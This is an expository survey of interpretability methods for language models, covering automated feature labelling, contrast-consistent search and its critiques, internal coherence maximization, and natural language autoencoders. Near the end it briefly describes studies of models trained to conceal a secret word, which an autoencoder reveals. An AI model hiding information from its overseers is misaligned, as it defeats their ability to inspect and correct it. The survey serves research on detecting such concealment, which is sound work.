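Detection tends to miss labels that are slightly too broad, because the passages it uses where the feature is inactive are usually random. If the label were "words of dislike in titles", few random passages would contain a title with "loathes" or "despises", so the test would seldom reveal the error. Generation and detection therefore work best together.

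A scoring rule can't help much if it's unclear what the label covers. Huang and colleagues had suggested describing neurons in a programming language, and Boggust and colleagues have since built something similar. In their notation, a "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all the forms of a word, and a "field" matches a whole category, such as colours. Any of these can be limited to a context. Someone labelling the Llama feature would have to choose between the symbol "Hates" and the lexeme "hate", which also covers "hated", and decide whether to add the context "film titles", and each choice leads to different predictions. On features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2, these descriptions did about as well as ones in ordinary English. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for the two English methods.

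### Using failed tests to improve labels

If a computer can run the generation test automatically, it can also use the results to write better labels. He and colleagues trained a language model to do this. Their model never reads a feature's strongest examples. It receives the feature's direction *v*, which the program adds to the activation *h* at one position in the model's prompt, scaled to the same length:

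*h*′ = *h* + (‖*h*‖ / ‖*v*‖) *v*

The model first learned to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. It then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand features, and a second model wrote four texts for each candidate. Each candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on those texts. Training rewarded the model for preferring high-scoring candidates over plausible ones that scored lower. After two rounds, the label for one Llama feature had changed from naval ships and their specifications, with a generative accuracy of 0, to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, with a generative accuracy of 1.

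The final scores are external checks on the features tested, because He and colleagues used features that the model had not seen in training and different prompts to write the sentences. But the model had been trained for the same kind of test, and narrow labels have an advantage in generation tests. He and colleagues found signs of this when they increased the candidates per feature from two to ten. Generative accuracy rose steadily, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. They attribute this to a preference for labels with trigger words over labels that capture the feature's broader meaning.

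In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models to label a feature from its direction, and measured how often these labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. For their largest model, agreement was highest in an early layer, at 52% to 81% depending on the test set, and fell as low as 20% in a late layer. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct. Neuronpedia's labels were themselves inferred from examples that strongly activated the feature, so a model that learned their mistakes would score well.

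*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests several hypotheses about each feature before settling on a description. GPT-5 reads the feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of them about what should *not* activate the feature. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, which the program runs through the model that contains the feature. GPT-5 then reads the activations and either accepts the hypothesis, rejects it after repeated failures, refines it if the match was partial, or keeps it and tries a different sentence to find out why the prediction failed. When every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 combines the accepted ones into a description.

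One feature in Qwen3 4B, a model from Alibaba, had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature did not activate when SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", so the final label mentions only "can't". In Gemma 2 2B, a feature labelled as thread synchronization in computer code activated on locking commands in several programming languages but not on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. The original label was not wrong, but nobody had tested where the feature stopped responding.

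Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 to write the labels for both. On new text, SAGE's labels had an average generative accuracy of 0.59, compared with 0.30 for Neuronpedia's. On existing text, the average simulation scores were closer, at 0.71 and 0.64. Two labels can therefore score similarly on existing text but very differently on new text. These averages cover 120 features, so they are more reliable than the results for any single layer. The tests in SAGE's refinement loop are not external checks, because their results helped to write the label, but Han and colleagues based the final scores on other sentences.

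### Features that need several labels

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate meanings that single neurons mix together, but some of their features still respond to unrelated things. Because SAGE follows several hypotheses at once, it can accept more than one. For a feature in an early layer of Qwen3 4B, it produced two descriptions. One was the word "amnesty" in lower case and not as part of "Amnesty International", and the other was the words "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong".

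All four words contain an "m" followed closely by "st", but so do "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which SAGE's description lists as near misses that don't activate the feature. The list of words is clumsy, but it fits the tests better than a single description based on this spelling pattern. There may still be a simpler rule, perhaps one that depends on how the model divides words into tokens.

PRISM, a labelling method from 2025, allows for this by sorting a feature's examples into groups of similar texts and labelling each group separately. But each additional label can cover more of the feature's firings, so a long enough list will match any set of examples. A label should therefore stay on the list only if it predicts firings on new text.

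### What activates a feature and what it does

All of these labels describe what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a full description must also include how the feature affects the model's output. One of their features activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but when they amplify it, the model writes about war. The feature seems to promote the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war", which neither the activating sentences nor the output would suggest alone.

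They tried two ways of writing labels from outputs. The simpler one, VocabProj, applies the model's last step directly to the feature's direction *v*:

*w* = *W*·LayerNorm(*v*)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and *W* is the matrix that converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4o mini reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most on average. VocabProj is cheaper, but only TokenChange runs the model to see what the feature does.

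Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones written from the examples that activate each feature most strongly. They tested about 9,600 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2, and 2,560 neurons from Llama. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they amplified the feature at four strengths on each of three open-ended prompts. They did the same with two random features and asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

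Labels based on strongly activating examples did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15 to 30 points). Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both. But both tests are easy to pass. One activating sentence out of five is enough to pass the input test if the feature doesn't activate on any of the neutral sentences. A vague label can pass the output test if the texts for the random features happen to be about something else.

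Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features, and for 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The remaining 13% had labels with no clear relation. One feature had an input label about notable places, organisations and events, and an output label about self-reflection and purpose.

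Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature when none were known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied 1,850 "dead" features, which never activate on the text used to study them. They tried about 1,600 prompts on each feature. Some were sentences that fitted its output labels, and the rest were random combinations of its top and bottom tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and 9% of those from MLP layers. With so many attempts per feature, a single success is weak evidence for the label. Of the features that activated, only 12% responded to one of the written sentences, while 73% responded to a prompt made up of a start marker and a single token.

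The difference between triggers and effects matters for steering. Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, gave features two scores, both using the tokens that a projection like VocabProj ranks highest. The input score measures how well those tokens match what activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when someone amplifies the feature. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores were significantly better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even if they looked relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour does not produce the best steering.

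Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar gap in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to predict the recipient's name. Some features responded very selectively to particular names, and ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts when fifteen such features were ablated at once. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. When Munigety changed the wording or the names, the features' effects weakened considerably, even where the features fired as before. This is one author's study of one task in a small model, but it shows that a description of what triggers a feature can remain accurate on new text while a claim about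 the feature's effect becomes false.

A feature's trigger label and effect label can both be correct. "Activates on text about business" and "makes the model write about war" are compatible, because the first describes the feature's inputs and the second describes its effect on outputs. The bare labels "business" and "war" do compete if people use each as an account of what the feature represents, since "business" then wrongly implies that the feature makes the model write about business, and "war" that it activates on text about war. The theories of meaning discussed earlier also differ here, with Neander's tying content to what causes a signal and Millikan's to how later stages use it. For most practical purposes, it is better to state both the trigger and the effect and test them separately, although several explanations can pass the same intervention test, as happens with the XOR networks.

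The combined description should also imply a prediction that neither part implies alone. If the feature promotes "war" in commercial settings, ablating it should make "trade war" less likely in an article about tariffs but have little effect on an account of the Battle of Waterloo. For the 13% of features whose two labels have no clear relation, there is no combined description to test yet.

### The same scores from random networks

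In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined whether high scores on these tests show that a model has learned the concepts in the labels. To get networks that had learned nothing, they took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the original and random networks, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the features and score the labels by fuzzing.

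In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. To check that the test could give low scores, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a word no longer had the same vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

The contrast between these results suggests why random networks do so well. Suppose the input is a mixture of features, as in superposition, so that *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and *z* contains their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves *z* the same, so a sparse autoencoder can still find the features. A real network also has nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random networks preserved the input's sparse structure and perhaps increased it. If a word always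 enters the network as the same vector, a random network can therefore have a feature for that word, and a language model can label the feature correctly.

The random-network control doesn't show that the labels are false. A label such as "the word 'river'" may correctly describe a feature in a random network and predict perfectly when it fires. But a high score doesn't establish that the network learned the concept in training. Korznikov and colleagues later raised a similar doubt by leaving the autoencoder's directions almost random, whereas in this control the autoencoder is fully trained and the network is random.

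Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would tell the two kinds of network apart. For each feature, they calculated what share *p*ₜ of its total activation fell on each token *t* in its strongest examples, and then the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose through the layers, as it should if later features are more abstract. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, because a feature that fires equally on eight unrelated tokens also has an entropy of 3 bits.

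Heap and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in which interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer networks, and they also found a clearer gap in their own smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare as most words are, so random networks may have less existing structure to preserve. They also say that trained networks may contain much more than random ones, and that the average scores fail to show it.

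Steering tests should be harder for a random network to pass, because it can't produce intelligible text for a judge to compare with the label. The random network gives a baseline for trigger labels. It might well have a feature that fires on "Hates" wherever the word appears. A feature that fires on "Hates" only in film titles would be better evidence of learning, because the same word would have to produce different activations in different contexts.

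## A "truth" direction selected for logical consistency

People labeled sparse autoencoder features after finding them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with the label "true" and looks for a direction in a language model's activations that has the logical consistency expected of truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to extract a model's knowledge without relying on its output, which may repeat common misconceptions, or on human labels, which may be wrong. They hoped that few features besides truth would take opposite values for a statement and its negation, so a direction that did would probably represent truth.

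### Searching without labels

The method needs a set of yes/no questions but not their answers. Each question becomes a contrast pair, two texts *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations at the last token.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. The difference between true and false remains as long as "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and "No" to others.

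A linear probe then converts each normalised activation *a* into a probability that the text is true:

*p*(*x*) = σ(*θ*·*a* + *b*)

where *θ* is the direction, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this requirement but is useless, so the second term, the confidence loss, favours probes that put one of the two probabilities close to 0.

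| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe answers a question by averaging *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), with an average above 0.5 meaning "yes". The losses do not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so they used the labels to make that one choice.

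They tested the method on six models and ten datasets, including datasets on review sentiment, article topics, story endings and common sense. The averages below leave out one model that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Here, each vector is the difference between the two normalised activations in a pair.

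| Method | Uses labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's own probabilities for the two answers, after calibration | No | 67.2% |
| PCA | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe | Yes | 83.7% |

Probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it is unlikely that they had learned a quirk of one dataset. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They report that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, even though the gap looks like evidence that the model represented correct answers it did not give.

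These accuracies are a predictive check showing that the direction correlates with truth on these datasets. But a well-informed person's answers to these questions would be almost the same as the true answers.

### Any yes/no property passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the losses don't favour truth over any other yes/no property of the questions. Let *h* now stand for such a property (not, as earlier, for the activations), with a value of 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. An example is whether the question mentions an animal. Theorem 1 is about the probe with

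*p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*

We can check it by substitution:

- Consistency loss: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0
- Confidence loss: min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0, because one of the two is always 0
- Answer: ½[*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)] = *h*

So this probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "yes" exactly when the question has the property. If the property is mentioning an animal, it answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?". The losses don't reveal the problem because each pair's loss depends only on its own two halves, not on the answers to other questions. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to answer 20 yes/no questions, and each has a probe with zero loss.

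Theorem 2 extends this to probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting both of a probe's probabilities from 1 flips its answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it is low only when one of the probabilities is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a flaw and use a version that treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, which gives 0.01 in both cases. With this version, flipping a probe's answers wherever they differ from any chosen set produces a probe that gives the chosen answers and has the same loss.

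The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. A linear probe can only read what the network already represents along some direction, and we wouldn't expect a network to have a direction for most arbitrary sets of answers. Truth could therefore still be the only consistent property that a linear probe can express. But that would be because of the network and the training procedure, not the losses. Farquhar and colleagues know of no good argument that either the network or the training procedure favours truth, so they ran experiments to find out what CCS learns in practice.

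### "Banana" and "Shed"

Their main model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and their first task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of the prompt for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, and trained each method from 50 random starting points.

The unsupervised methods did well until the extra words were added, when their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means, which sorts the data into two clusters, separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes also did this, with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still worked, so the activations did contain the sentiment of the review.

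Other settings gave less clear results. On a task about the topics of short texts, PCA and k-means still predicted the right answer well, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the random word. Distracting text also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model.

It's not obvious how CCS could learn this at all. Both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. The probe in Theorem 1 has to combine the random word with the answer:

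| Random word | Answer in the text | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 1 |

This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR), which depends on whether two things match. A linear probe can't compute it from one direction for the word and another for the answer, so the network must already have a separate direction for the combination. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) give this explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and cite evidence from Sam Marks that language models represent such combinations. The "positive" and "negative" texts each contain equal numbers of bananas and sheds, so the combination has the same average in both groups and normalisation doesn't remove its direction.

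The direction CCS is supposed to find has the same form. It combines the review's sentiment with the answer, since an answer is correct if it is "positive" for a positive review or "negative" for a negative one. The losses are the same whether the answer is combined with sentiment or with the banana feature.

### Alice's opinions

The next experiment used a distraction more likely to appear in real datasets than the word "banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only when the prompt stated her opinion five times in different words.

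The description "Alice's opinion" also needs testing. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "positive" or "negative" appears twice in each text, once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, and that the probe might only detect whether the two words are the same. Both descriptions fit the results equally well. A simple test would be to state Alice's opinion without either word, as in "Alice loved this film." If the probe stopped tracking her opinion, it had probably been matching words.

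The third experiment never stated Alice's opinion on the text. The task was to choose between two topics for a text, and the prompt began with three examples of Alice doing this. In the modified version, she gave the wrong answer whenever the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half of the texts were about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts and did well on the rest, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. Laurito and colleagues later could not replicate this on three other models, where CCS remained accurate. That makes this the weakest of the three results, although it would have been the best evidence that CCS can find a character's beliefs.

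### Does the consistency loss do anything?

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers CCS and PCA gave to the same questions. If two methods have accuracies *A* and *B* and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on a share *AB* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) of the questions, which is 68% when both are 80% accurate. CCS and PCA always agreed more often than this. Since PCA has no consistency loss, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the loss probably contributes little. Scott Emmons had already suggested this after noticing that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original results.

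Laurito and colleagues give a reason to expect the agreement. Let *X* and *Y* be the readings along some direction for the two texts in a pair. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so the variance of the difference, which PCA maximises, is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*)

where E denotes an average over the pairs. This is large when the readings are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and when they have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favours consistent directions without an explicit loss for them. The agreement doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant, but it does support Farquhar's main conclusion that both methods find whatever property makes the largest difference between the two halves of the pairs.

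### Searching through a short list

Collin Burns suggests that even if several features are consistent, there may be few enough to list and check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model predicting internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic would rule out the "Banana" feature but not a feature that represents a coherent character's beliefs. They present this as a conjecture about powerful models, and there is still little direct evidence for it because the attempt to replicate the third experiment failed.

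It is also unclear what CCS should find in a model trained only to predict text, because such a model may have no beliefs apart from those of the writers it imitates. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether a probe has found the model's knowledge or a writer's, but we can still ask whether the probe's answers are true.

The choice of prompt raises a similar problem. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. On this set, the unsupervised methods became more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such instructions. This argument is less convincing than their others, because Burns and colleagues had already said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true,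 and the instructions may cause it to do that. But a researcher who doesn't know the answers still has no principled way to choose the prompt.

### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method by changing the normalisation. They averaged the two activations in each pair and clustered the averages, ideally with all the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and all the "Shed" pairs in another. They then normalised the activations separately within each cluster. Every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has the same value for the combination of word and answer, so subtracting the cluster's average removes that value.

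The table gives average accuracies on film reviews for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

A supervised probe scored 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the repair recovers much, but not all, of the loss. Alice's opinion also generally had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported in the original experiments. Few of the Mistral probes followed her opinion, though other models were more susceptible.

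The repair depends on the clusters not tracking the answer. If they had separated positive reviews from negative ones, every "positive" text in the first cluster would have been true, and normalisation would have removed the answer along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues assume that the average of a pair contains no information about the answer, which they say seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation.

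Cluster normalisation didn't remove the effect of the prompt. On a set of deceptive true/false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one about a careful professor, and normalisation changed neither score by more than a point. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Labels that predict one another

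A more successful method from 2025 looks for a consistent set of labels instead of a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization (ICM). Given some claims *x*ᵢ, it searches for true/false labels *y*ᵢ with a high value of

*U* = *α* Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

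where *P* is the probability that the language model assigns to a label after reading the other claims and their labels, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction is a breach of a simple rule, for instance that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time, usually keeping changes that increase *U*. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

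Wen and colleagues compared the accuracy of the resulting models with that of CCS and of models trained on reference labels. These labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdworkers' judgements for the third.

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Recognising correct maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
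| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The TruthfulQA result is especially informative because labels that followed popular belief would often be wrong there. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test data in pretraining, but their method also worked on data that Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could not have seen. An assistant they trained from that model using ICM labels scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

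Unlike CCS, ICM compares questions with one another. An arbitrary set of labels scores low because seeing some of the labels doesn't help the model predict the rest. Wen and colleagues credit this mutual predictability with most of the method's success. Removing the logical rules made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, though on Alpaca the search then nearly always gave every claim the same label.

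Labels can be mutually predictable without being true. If each prompt stated Alice's opinion, labels that matched her opinion would be easy to predict from one another. Wen and colleagues showed a related limit using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to associate the sun with quality, and ICM did no better than guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like this can match supervised training. It treats coherence as regularisation, a preference that keeps a learner from fitting its data in arbitrary ways, and argues that a pretrained model is the best available source of that preference. If that is right, the method will find the truth when the most natural way for the model to sort the claims is by whether they are true.

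### When something else stands out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on data where another feature might be more prominent than truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and altered a randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution, to imitate sycophancy, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the model, and that people's opinions are more prominent than verb tense.

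They also used political statements with two uncorrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, the answers from nearly all the methods matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions combined many PCA directions. These results are more worrying than the "Banana" experiment, because political leaning is a natural property of the statements and a researcher might not notice that a probe had learned it.

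Imbalanced data causes a separate problem. After normalisation, the differences between the paired activations add up to zero across the training set, and so do their readings along any direction. A linear probe therefore can't answer "yes" to every training question, even if "yes" is always right. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct. But they did as well as usual or better when every solution was incorrect, which Canavan and colleagues did not expect.

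In the more realistic version of this test, methods had to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sequences that were 99% or 100% safe. The score was the chance that a random safe sequence would rank above a random malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, and no commands, scored 0.87 on the larger of two models but only 0.67 on the smaller.

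A third test mixed the maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to their labels for the opinions as to those for the maths. Canavan and colleagues report that one method, which repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Earlier work had found that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

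Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or any other method that trains the whole model, so their results don't contradict Wen's. Truth or helpfulness may have been the most prominent property on Wen's benchmarks, but that is difficult to know in advance for a task without labels.

### Separating "true" from "what a character believes"

Accuracy on a whole dataset is a poor way to separate these descriptions. Suppose a character is wrong about 50 of 1,000 questions. A probe that matches the character's answers perfectly will be 95% accurate, and so will a truth probe that makes random errors on 5% of the questions. On the 50 questions the character gets wrong, the first probe will score 0% and the second about 95%. Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of check by scoring each probe against both Alice's opinions and the correct answers, and they recommend it for future methods.

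Researchers can also test a truth probe without knowing the correct answers. They ask the same question twice, changing only what Alice thinks, and the probe fails if its answer changes. But the test covers only characters that somebody thought to include, so a probe that follows the opinions of an unnamed "average internet user" would pass.

To rule out human opinion in general, researchers need labels that don't come from human judgement. Wen and colleagues used such labels in a test where the model read two blog posts and decided which one a man had written. The correct answers came from the bloggers' descriptions of themselves. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and ICM 79.7%, so ICM can't simply have reproduced the annotators' judgements. Maths problems that a computer can check would also work.

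Steering the model along the direction could also help, as a causal check on what the direction represents. Steering should change the model's answers whoever is speaking if the direction represents what the model treats as true, but should mainly change what the model writes on Alice's behalf if it represents her opinion. The activations might contain both, so the researcher would need to try the same intervention with several speakers and with none.

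None of these label-based tests can distinguish truth from the beliefs of an expert who is right about every question with a known answer. The two would differ only on questions people can't yet answer, which are the ones CCS was meant for. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure on those questions could go unnoticed.

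## Natural language autoencoders and descriptions tested by reconstruction

The labels discussed so far describe single units or directions. A natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation vector at one token in a few short paragraphs of ordinary text. A single description may cover the topic of a passage, the likely next word and something the model is supposedly planning.

CCS tested a direction for logical consistency, but descriptions from a natural language autoencoder are tested by whether a second network can rebuild the activation from the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. There is no correct description to compare the text with, because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

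### From activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models. For each, they left the model being studied unchanged and made two copies of it.

One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Its input is a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector, and the researchers insert the activation at one position in that prompt, where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then generates an explanation one token at a time. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

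Plain copies can't do this, because language models aren't trained on inputs where a middle-layer activation replaces a word. The verbalizer's first outputs were nonsense, so the researchers gave both copies some initial training. They cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each shortened passage and listed the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. Claude was given only the passages, so its descriptions were guesses about what the activations contained.

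In the main stage of training, both copies learn together to minimise the reconstruction loss:

*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is again an activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the text the verbalizer wrote for it, *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction, and E is an average over many activations and texts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of text that led to small errors. Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, so a penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's warm-start style helps keep it readable.

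Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The warm start alone usually gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula compares one vector with another, so a false statement in *z* lowers the FVE only if it moves the reconstruction away from *h*.

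### Evidence that the texts are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations improved along with the reconstructions, using five tests in which they could predict some of what an activation should contain. In all three models, the explanations did better as the FVE rose, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read only the original passage would do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing versions of an autoencoder but can't show that it finds anything a reader of the passage would miss.

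An explanation is more impressive when it contains something the model was trained to hide. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave a verbalizer the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and the resulting text revealed the word for most of the models.

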